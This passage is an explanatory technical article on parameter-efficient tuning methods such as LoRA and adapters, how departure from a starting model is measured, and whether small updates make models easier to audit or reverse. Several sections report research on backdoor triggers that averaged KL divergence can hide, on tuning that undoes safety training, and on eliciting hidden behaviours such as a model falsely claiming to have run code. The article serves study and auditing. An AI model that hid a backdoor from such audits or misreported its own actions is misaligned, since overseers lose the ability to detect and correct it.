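# Parameter-efficient tuning: how far it moves a model from its pretrained behaviour, and whether that makes the model easier to control

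## What is parameter-efficient tuning, and how is a departure from the starting model measured?

Parameter-efficient tuning is a family of methods that adapt a trained neural network to a new purpose by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a network learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. Engineers adopted these methods mainly to save memory and storage, but the methods may also affect how easily people can control a model. If training changes only a small part of the model, its behaviour may stay closer to what it was, and people may be able to see what changed and reverse it more easily.

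A language model usually goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting raw pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Instruction tuning trains it further on prompts paired with good responses, and developers often add a round of reinforcement learning that rewards preferred answers. Much of a model's safety training, such as learning to refuse dangerous requests, happens at this stage. Fine-tuning means any further training of this kind, including what a hospital or software firm later does with its own data. Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts pretraining at tens of trillions of tokens and describes it as wasteful to use a terabit of weights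 to record what a model learned from a megabit or gigabit of later data.

### Full fine-tuning and the smaller methods

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the tuned weights as the original weights plus an update, which in full fine-tuning has as many entries as the model. Each tuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred copies need about 35 terabytes. With their method, each version adds a file of about 35 megabytes to one shared model, so a hundred versions take roughly 354 gigabytes.

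*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, defines the whole family in terms of two sets of parameters. One set holds the pretrained weights and stays frozen. Training adjusts only the other set, which may consist of new parameters or of a chosen few of the old ones. When the trained parameters are new, they can sit in a file of their own, and that file is an adapter: load it and the model behaves in the tuned way, leave it out and the starting model runs as before. (The starting model is the model as it stood just before the tuning in question.)

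Most of these methods act on the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each transformer layer has two main parts. In attention, each token draws information from other tokens. Vectors called keys help determine how much it draws from each one, and vectors called values carry the information. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

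W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the matrix that the tuned model uses. A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, which the user sets before training, and α is a constant that scales the update. Training changes A and B but leaves W frozen. An input vector passes through W and, separately, through A and then B. A reduces the vector to r numbers, and B expands them back to full length. The model adds the results of the two paths. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the update can act. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the tuned model is identical to the starting model.

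A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the thin matrices A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries each, which makes 65,536 trained parameters, or 0.39% of the original count. Rank 16 doubles that to 0.78%. At rank 2,048, A and B together have as many entries as the matrix they modify, so there is no saving. The number of trained parameters doesn't determine the size of the update. Multiplying every entry of B by 100 makes the update 100 times larger without adding any parameters.

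LoRA can be applied at different ranks and to different sets of matrices, and a result for one setting may not hold for another. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) report in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that adapting every matrix in the layer has since become the usual advice. Thinking Machines compared the options on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. LoRA did worse on the attention matrices at rank 256 than on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, although the two runs trained almost the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion).

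After training, an engineer can merge the update into the original weights by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the sum. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original, and Hu and colleagues note that subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W.

In an older method, **bottleneck adapters**, small networks are added to the model. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two into each transformer layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each adapter projects its input from d numbers down to m, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to d, and adds the result to the original input. This takes 2md + d + m parameters per adapter. The parameters start near zero, so each adapter initially leaves its input almost unchanged, and tuning again begins very close to the starting model. However, the nonlinear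 step means that adapters can't be merged into the existing matrices, so they slow the model down. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% when GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards, processed one short input at a time.

**IA3**, introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), trains even fewer parameters. It multiplies the keys, the values and the inner feed-forward activations, entry by entry, by learned vectors. Every entry in these vectors starts at one, so the model is unchanged at first. According to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), IA3 trains about 0.02% of the parameters of a three-billion-parameter model, and LoRA trained 16 times as many in the same comparison. Scaling a matrix's output is the same as scaling its rows, so IA3's vectors can also be merged into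 the weights.

**Prefix tuning and prompt tuning** leave the weight matrices unchanged and add trained vectors to the model's context. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train a short run of vectors at every layer, which later tokens can attend to as if they were extra words of context. Their prefixes for turning tables into text had about 250,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in the model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) add trained vectors at the input layer only. Five such vectors for an 11-billion-parameter model contain 20,480 parameters. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReasonCACHE* that prompt tuning amounts to prefix tuning in which the added vectors at the upper layers must be ones that the frozen model computes from the trained input.

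In the table, every method except IA3, which has no size setting, has a nominal size of 8 (its rank, bottleneck width or number of added positions). The model's vectors have 4,096 entries.

| Method | What training adds | Trained parameters | Can it merge into the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Two thin matrices beside a weight matrix | 65,536 per matrix | Yes |
| Bottleneck adapter | A small network after a sub-layer | 69,640 per insert | No |
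| IA3 | A scaling vector | 4,096 per vector | Yes |
| Prefix tuning | Keys and values at every layer | 65,536 per layer | No |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors at the input | 32,768 for the whole model | No |

LoRA is by far the most common method in practice. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected 49,982 adapter configuration files from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Of these, 48,007 used LoRA, 640 used prompt tuning, 608 used prefix tuning and 100 used IA3.

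### Four measures of change

People who say that a method "changes the model less" may be making any of four separate claims: that it trained fewer parameters, that the weights moved a shorter distance, that the outputs changed less, or that the change did less harm. The number of trained parameters is fixed before training starts, so it doesn't measure what training did to the model. Researchers use four kinds of measurement for that.

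The **size of the weight update** is calculated by subtracting the old weight matrix from the new one, squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This takes little compute and needs no test inputs, but it can mislead. Prefix and prompt tuning leave the original weights unchanged, so the measure is exactly zero however much the behaviour changes. Gupta and colleagues tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with prefixes and reached 41.92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Two updates of equal size can also differ in shape. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) decomposed weight matrices into independent directions and found that the two methods leave very different internal structure. Biderman and colleagues found that the updates from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that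 of typical LoRA settings.

**Shift in internal activations.** Activations are the intermediate vectors a model computes as it processes an input. A researcher feeds the same text to the starting and tuned models and measures the distance or angle between their vectors at a given layer. This works for every method in the table, including prefixes, and shows where in the network the two models differ. A large shift at one layer can still have little effect on the answer if later layers don't use it.

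**KL divergence between outputs.** A language model's output at each step is a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one distribution P differs from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Suppose the starting model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and tuning changes both to 0.5. Then the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532, or about 0.082 nats. Per-token values add up over a response. If every token contributed that much, a 200-token response would total about 16 nats, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

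The divergence also depends on which model is named first. In the same example, putting the tuned model first gives 0.087 nats, a trivial difference. The gap is larger if the starting model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and the tuned model complies 50% of the time. The divergence is then 0.64 nats with the starting model first and 1.61 with the tuned model first. The distribution named first supplies the weights in the sum and, in practice, the samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that in the "reverse" form associated with reinforcement learning, the samples come from the model under training. Putting the starting model first mostly measures changes in what that model used to say, while putting the tuned model first gives more weight to behaviour the starting model hardly ever showed, which is often what a safety auditor wants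 to know about.

The choice of inputs can matter more than either. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) puts the starting model first in the divergence and averages over prompts from the newly trained task. This is practical because those prompts are already available, whereas the set of all earlier tasks has no clear boundary. But an average over one set of prompts can hide large changes on rare inputs, such as those caused by a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, and the divergence is 5 nats on that prompt and zero on the rest, the average is 0.0005 nats and the model appears unchanged.

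**Scores on untrained tasks.** The last approach is to test abilities that the tuning did not target. A drop from the starting model's score is called forgetting. Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks, including HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Biderman and colleagues used HumanEval to measure what their models had *learned*, so whether a score counts as learning or forgetting depends on the training data. Multiple-choice tests of this kind are scored from the model's probabilities, without the model writing anything, so a model that had become hostile or evasive in conversation could keep its score.

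These measures are not interchangeable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence, estimated from 100 examples, and the drop in performance on untrained tasks, across all models, methods and datasets. In a linear fit, KL divergence therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found a closer relationship in their experiments. None of the four measures shows whether a change is harmful, since a model departs from its starting point whether it learns to refuse requests for malware or to comply with them. Harm has to be tested separately, for example with the eleven categories of safety hazard that Taraghi and colleagues used.

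### Which starting model?

Each of these measures compares a tuned model with a starting model, but the term "base model" means quite different things in different papers. Biderman and colleagues use it for Llama-2-7B without instruction tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues began their language experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and Taraghi and colleagues began with four instruction-tuned models.

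The choice of reference model matters because a model can move away from one reference point by moving towards another. Imagine a raw pretrained model that refuses a certain dangerous request 10% of the time. After instruction tuning it refuses 90% of the time. A firm then tunes it on customer-service data, and refusals fall to 30%. Measured by KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument, the final model is 0.79 nats from the instruction-tuned model but only 0.12 nats from the raw model. The instruction-tuned model was 1.76 nats from the raw model. The firm's tuning has moved the model back towards its pretrained behaviour and undone most of the safety training on this request.

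*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such reversals are a general tendency, which it calls elasticity. Its theory treats a language model as a program for compressing its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. The paper compares this to springs in series, where the softer spring stretches more. Because the pretraining text is vastly larger than the alignment data, the model loses its alignment first. The theorem assumes a model that fits all the datasets jointly, whereas fine-tuning takes them one after another, so the case for elasticity in fine-tuning rests largely on the experiments. Across several model types and sizes, performance under further tuning fell quickly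 at first, then much more slowly once the model had neared its pretraining distribution. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the same work also found consistently lower loss when training a model away from alignment than when training it towards alignment.

Reversing a model's tuning probably doesn't return it fully to its earlier state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on one dataset and then reversed the effect until their behavioural score matched the original model's. The reversed models still assigned a higher probability to the first dataset than the original model did, in every task and with all three random seeds. This difference generally grew with the length of the first training. Because a model can match its original score while retaining effects of later training, a claim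 that it has "reverted" needs support from more than one measure.

### Controllability, and the claim to test

Controllability, for a tuned model, can mean the ability to predict what tuning will change before running it, to find out afterwards what it changed, or to undo the change. It is possible to have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who keeps a copy of the old weights can undo a full fine-tune without understanding what it changed.

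Intuitively, smaller updates should help with all three. For prediction, the argument is that a frozen model can go wrong in fewer ways. Biderman and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier work that training fewer parameters keeps the tuned model close to its base. Lester and colleagues argue more strongly that prompt tuning, which freezes the core parameters, prevents the model from changing its general understanding of language and so makes it less likely to memorise quirks of the training set. Their evidence favours this view but is not conclusive. After training on questions about Wikipedia, prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points on questions about textbooks, but lost by 1.8 points on DROP, another Wikipedia set. Li and Liang found a similar advantage on unfamiliar topics but left the reason open.

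The adapter file contains the whole change, so an auditor who wants to find out what changed has 65,536 numbers to examine per matrix instead of 16.8 million. Undoing the change looks even easier, since it only takes unloading the file, or subtracting it if someone has merged it. Li and Liang suggested giving each user a separate prefix, so that deleting the prefix removes the user. Houlsby and colleagues claimed "perfect memory of previous tasks" for their adapters, reasoning that tasks share only frozen weights. That is true of the stored weights, and of each earlier task when its own adapter is in place. The claim doesn't cover how the model handles earlier tasks while the new adapter is switched on, which is how people will use it.

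The claim to test has two parts. The first is that training fewer parameters produces a smaller departure from the starting model, and the second is that a smaller or more compact change is easier to predict, inspect and reverse. Either could be true without the other. An adapter might change behaviour as much as full fine-tuning does and still be fully removable, or it might change behaviour very little but in a way that no auditor can interpret.

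## Does training fewer parameters limit how much behaviour can change?

The number of trained parameters limits how much information an update can store, but not how far the update can move the model's outputs. An adapter stored in 26 bytes, or 208 bits, has at most 2^208 possible settings, so training it can turn one starting model into at most that many different models. Any one of those models could still behave very differently from the starting model.

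### Capacity and distance

Arunan (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, sets out both limits for a simple case in which a single weight matrix feeds into a smooth function. The number of clearly distinct rank-r updates of a given size grows at least as fast as exp(c·r·d), where d is the width of the matrix and c is a constant. The number of bits it takes to specify one of them is the logarithm of that count. It therefore grows in proportion to r × d, just as the number of trained parameters does. The limit on distance has a different form:

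change in output ≤ L × ρ × ‖ΔW‖op

Here ρ is the length of the longest input, L is a constant that depends on the function after the matrix, and ‖ΔW‖op is the operator norm of the update, which is the most it can stretch any input of length 1. Neither the rank nor the number of parameters appears in this limit.

For example, two updates to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix can both have a Frobenius norm (the measure of update size described earlier) of 1. One could have full rank and consist of a million independent random entries, while the other has rank 1, so 2,000 trained numbers can specify it.

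| | Random full-rank update | Rank-1 update |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Frobenius norm | 1 | 1 |
| Typical change for a random input of length 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Largest change for any input of length 1 | 0.063 | 1 |

The typical change is the same for both updates because, for any matrix, the average squared output over random inputs of length 1 is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of columns. Here that is 1/1,000, so the typical change is its square root, about 0.032. The largest change depends on how the update spreads its size over different directions. The entries of the random matrix have a standard deviation of 0.001, so by random-matrix theory the largest change it can make is close to 2 × √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.063. The rank-1 update has all its size in one direction, and on the input that points in that direction it moves the output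 by 1, about 16 times further than the full-rank update can move it on any input.

The example shows only that training fewer parameters doesn't imply a smaller maximum change. It doesn't show that LoRA generally moves a model further than full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning can also produce any rank-1 update, and the updates it finds in practice are not random. The one guarantee is that the rank-1 update has no effect on inputs perpendicular to its single direction, which span 999 of the 1,000 dimensions. But that direction is learned in training, and it will tend to be one that the model's activations often contain.

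### A bound on the change in outputs

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so what matters is how much the changes differ from one another. If tuning raises one token's logit by 2, lowers another's by 1 and changes the rest by amounts in between, the changes span a range R of 3. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves that, for a single next-token prediction,

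KL(P‖Q) ≤ R²/8

In this case the divergence is at most 1.125 nats. To derive the bound, suppose the logits move gradually from their old values to their new ones as t runs from 0 to 1. The divergence is then the integral of (1 − t) times the variance of the logit changes under the probabilities at t. The logit changes lie in an interval of width R, so their variance is at most R²/4. Since (1 − t) integrates to 1/2, the divergence is at most R²/8. If the user samples at a temperature other than 1, R is the range after dividing the logits by the temperature.

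The bound can be quite tight. In the earlier example of two tokens whose probabilities go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each, R is 0.85 and the bound is 0.090 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.082. The bound is looser for large changes. For the model whose rate of compliance with a dangerous request rises from 1% to 50%, R is 4.6 and the bound is 2.64 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) proves that the divergence is also at most R, which is a tighter bound when R exceeds 8.

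Neither bound includes the parameter count, and a single trained number can make R large. For example, an adapter could have one parameter that multiplies every logit. If training sets it to 10, the two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 end up at about 0.9998 and 0.0002, and the divergence is 1.9 nats. Restricting the number of parameters therefore doesn't guarantee a small departure. That requires restricting the outputs, or both the size of the update and how much later layers can amplify it.

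### How much information does training supply?

If the number of trainable parameters limits how much a model can store from training, a small adapter should do as well as full fine-tuning whenever the training signal carries little information. Thinking Machines used this argument to explain why rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the task in its reinforcement-learning experiments. In supervised training, every token of the example answer is a target, so the signal grows with the length of the answer. In the policy gradient method the company used for reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives one reward at the end. If the reward only marks the answer right or wrong, it carries at most one bit of information.

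Thinking Machines' training run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each. At one bit of reward information per answer, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with rank 1 on every matrix, has three million parameters. At two bits per parameter, an estimate Thinking Machines takes from earlier research, the adapter could store about six million bits, almost 19 times what the rewards supplied.

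The formal version of the argument splits the update from one answer into a direction, which would make the answer more likely, and an advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The direction depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. If the advantage takes one of B values, that is at most log₂ B bits. A model that never earns a reward learns nothing from it, however many answers it writes. Thinking Machines notes that the log₂ B limit may apply only to policy gradient methods.

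The argument explains why a small adapter is enough for the task, but we can infer little from it about how far training moves the model from its pretrained behaviour. The reward bits identify which behaviour the trainer wants. If two behaviours are equally likely beforehand, one bit is enough to choose between them, however much they differ.

### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went far below LoRA's usual minimum. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen weight matrix, which breaks the matrix into independent directions and ranks them by strength. It keeps the r strongest (two in the main experiments) and trains only how the update recombines them:

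W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the decomposition and stay frozen. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many matrices throughout the model can share them, so the adapter can shrink to a single parameter.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. They used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters, stored in 26 bytes, and 95% with 120.

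The size of this gain is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the untuned model. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table of later results gives 88.2%, a figure from other researchers' work, which would make the gain about three points. The same table lists 76.0% as the score of the smaller three-billion-parameter model. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results on harder mathematics. Across six benchmarks, the untuned model averaged 40.3%. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the average to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

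Supervised training did much worse at these sizes. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the data doesn't separate what matters for the answer from irrelevant details such as phrasing and layout, so the model has to use capacity on all of it. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers correlate with higher rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out across many fresh samples. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is confounded because the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written itself. The gap might narrow if it trained on its own solutions.

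The task seems to have needed far less information than the rewards could supply. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers each, produced 90,000 rewards and so at most 90,000 bits, but the adapter could hold only 208 bits.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, compared how much information supervised training and GRPO store in an adapter. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition with each method, to about 94% accuracy or slightly more. Supervised training stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. In a different task, they planted secrets, such as random two-digit codes, that the model could learn only from the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit identifiers. GRPO stored none of either,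 because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so received almost no reward for one.

These results broadly support Morris and colleagues' explanation, but they also qualify the one-bit argument. When a model already produces an answer often, GRPO rewards the complete answer repeatedly, so the adapter can memorise it. The one-bit limit restricts what the model can learn about answers it doesn't produce.

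### Does tuning select abilities or store them?

Thirteen parameters are too few to contain instructions for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues theorise that the model already has the knowledge and that tuning changes only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Similarly, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Tina* that ordinary LoRA, under reinforcement learning, quickly adapts the model to the format of reasoning that earns rewards and leaves most of its knowledge unchanged. On this view, a few parameters select a behaviour that the frozen weights already make possible.

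*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to that model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%.

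The same study tested whether pretraining supplies the ability. The researchers' best score with Olmo3-7B was 1.1% when they started from random weights, compared with 67.6% from pretrained weights. They also found that reaching an ability takes far fewer bits after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version's score. The post-training mix included training data for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which may explain part of that drop.

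Critics of the selection view point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if tuning only uncovered existing knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the information needed depends on the target score. In their own results, SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about six gigabytes. Selection seems to account for much of the early improvement, which takes little information, but probably not for all of the later improvement.

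Other work finds the same pattern when it varies the number of trained parameters directly. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of the useful information a model absorbs. For each training example, it subtracts the finished model's average error on new examples from the model's prediction error when it first sees the example, then adds up the results. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* finds that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a single example can sometimes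 be enough. For example, suppose a model can already apply 1,024 different rules, and one example fits only one of them. That example supplies the ten bits needed to choose the rule, but it would be far too little to teach the rule to a model that didn't already know it.

The selection account could become circular if the only evidence that an ability was already present were that training a few parameters brought it out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using separate evidence. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only a random 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters. The false claims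 about code reached 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter, and the other two behaviours reached 0%.

The results for Gemma3-27b-it suggest that a model's existing tendencies matter as well as its abilities. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and 5% of the adapter was enough to bring this out. It took at least 25% to make the model answer English questions in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence, although neither requires much new knowledge. This difference between existing and new behaviours disappeared when the researchers trained too large a share of the parameters. An adapter of ordinary size can therefore instil tendencies that the starting model never showed.

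Even if training a few parameters only selects among behaviours a model already has, it can move the model far from its starting point. Suppose a model responds in a hostile tone to 1% of prompts, and tuning makes it do so every time. The behaviour was already there, but the KL divergence, KL(tuned ‖ starting), is at least ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats per response. Raw pretrained models have learned from very varied text, so tuning can select many behaviours that no developer would want. *Bits That Count* makes the related point that a model that has a dangerous ability but hasn't been given the right prompt poses a very different risk from one that lacks the ability.

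The evidence from the smallest adapters is also narrow. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to robotics, using between a handful and a few hundred parameters to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it.

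### What a capacity limit rules out

A small adapter can't memorise a large dataset. To measure how much one can hold, Tan and colleagues trained adapters on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. The total also depended on where the adapters were placed. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of nearly the same size on the attention matrices.

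If each parameter can hold at least two bits, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix of a seven-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters, can hold at least 80 million bits, or ten megabytes. That is enough for about three million random eight-digit identifiers, compared with seven in the 26 bytes of the 13-parameter adapter. Thinking Machines puts ordinary text at roughly one bit per token, so ten megabytes would cover about 80 million tokens. This is ample for many fine-tuning datasets but a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. When Thinking Machines trained low-rank adapters on larger supervised datasets, the adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

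Very small adapters also come with a guarantee about performance on new problems. If an adapter can't memorise its training problems, a high score on them must partly reflect something more general. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this kind. In the simplest version, an adapter of b bits trained on n problems scores higher on those problems than on new ones of the same kind by at most

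√[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 9.9 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with three million 16-bit parameters, the formula gives a limit far above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also requires that the starting model hasn't seen the training problems, which is uncertain for Qwen. And it covers only the score on the trained task, so it gives no assurance about how the model behaves elsewhere.

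Limiting an update's rank also limits how accurately it can reproduce a particular change. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the KL error that remains in a transformer's attention when an update of limited rank approximates the desired one. If the desired change needs many independent directions, a low-rank adapter can only approximate it. But this error measures distance from the desired change, and the adapted model may still be far from its pretrained behaviour.

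Some unwanted changes need very little storage. Specifying a six-token backdoor trigger from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens takes about 102 bits. If the starting model can already produce the harmful behaviour, the update needs to store little beyond the trigger and the choice of behaviour. An ordinary adapter with room for 80 million bits has far more capacity than this requires. A 13-parameter adapter might be unable to express such a rule, however, because its few numbers act through fixed random matrices.

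## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning when both methods train on the same data for the same length of time. The difference is large for some kinds of data and close to zero for others, and poor settings can make LoRA forget more. The evidence for LoRA's advantage comes from experiments, since training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

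### The original experiments

The claim that LoRA forgets less comes mainly from Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B, a raw pretrained model, on either code or mathematics. For each subject, they tried both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens, taken from Python files on GitHub for code and from web pages with mathematical content for mathematics. Instruction tuning used questions and answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics), with up to 16 passes over the data. In every case they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to all the weight matrices in each layer.

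HumanEval measured learning for code, GSM8K measured learning for mathematics, and the average of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge described earlier measured forgetting. The models that changed least scored about 0.65 on this average. Random guessing would score about 0.33, since WinoGrande offers two choices per question and the other tests usually offer four.

After 16 epochs of instruction tuning on code, the model scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning, 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA and 0.609 with rank-16 LoRA. Full fine-tuning had removed about three-quarters of the model's margin over guessing, and rank-64 LoRA a little under half. In mathematics the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for rank-256 LoRA. Continued pretraining showed the same contrast. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 0.545 and rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617, but after 20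 billion tokens of mathematics they scored 0.618 and 0.616. One likely reason is that the mathematical web pages are mostly English sentences, so they resemble the original pretraining text more than Python files do.

Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA with two ordinary ways of restraining full fine-tuning: weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off some attention connections during training. On the code instructions, adding either one made little difference to how much the model learned or forgot. With LoRA at rank 256, the model learned as much and forgot less.

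The researchers also compared generated text. They sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted how many were different. The starting model produced the most distinct solutions, the fully tuned model produced the fewest, and the LoRA models fell in between. The order was the same for correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is crude, because two programs that differ only in layout count as different. It also measures only variety, and two models can write equally varied but quite different programs. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes more direct evidence from earlier work on instruction tuning, in which LoRA shifted the probabilities of individual tokens less than full fine-tuning did.

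### Did LoRA forget less because it learned less?

Some of LoRA's advantage in retaining old abilities might come from learning less, since a model that doesn't change at all forgets nothing. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, rank-256 LoRA scored 0.224 on HumanEval and full fine-tuning scored 0.263.

To check, we can save copies of each model throughout training, choose one from each method with similar scores on the trained task, and compare how much they have forgotten. The table compares full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA this way, using published results from Biderman and colleagues.

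| Training data | Method | Length of training | Trained task | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | LoRA | 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| | Full | 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA | 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| | Full | 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | LoRA | 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
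| | Full | 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
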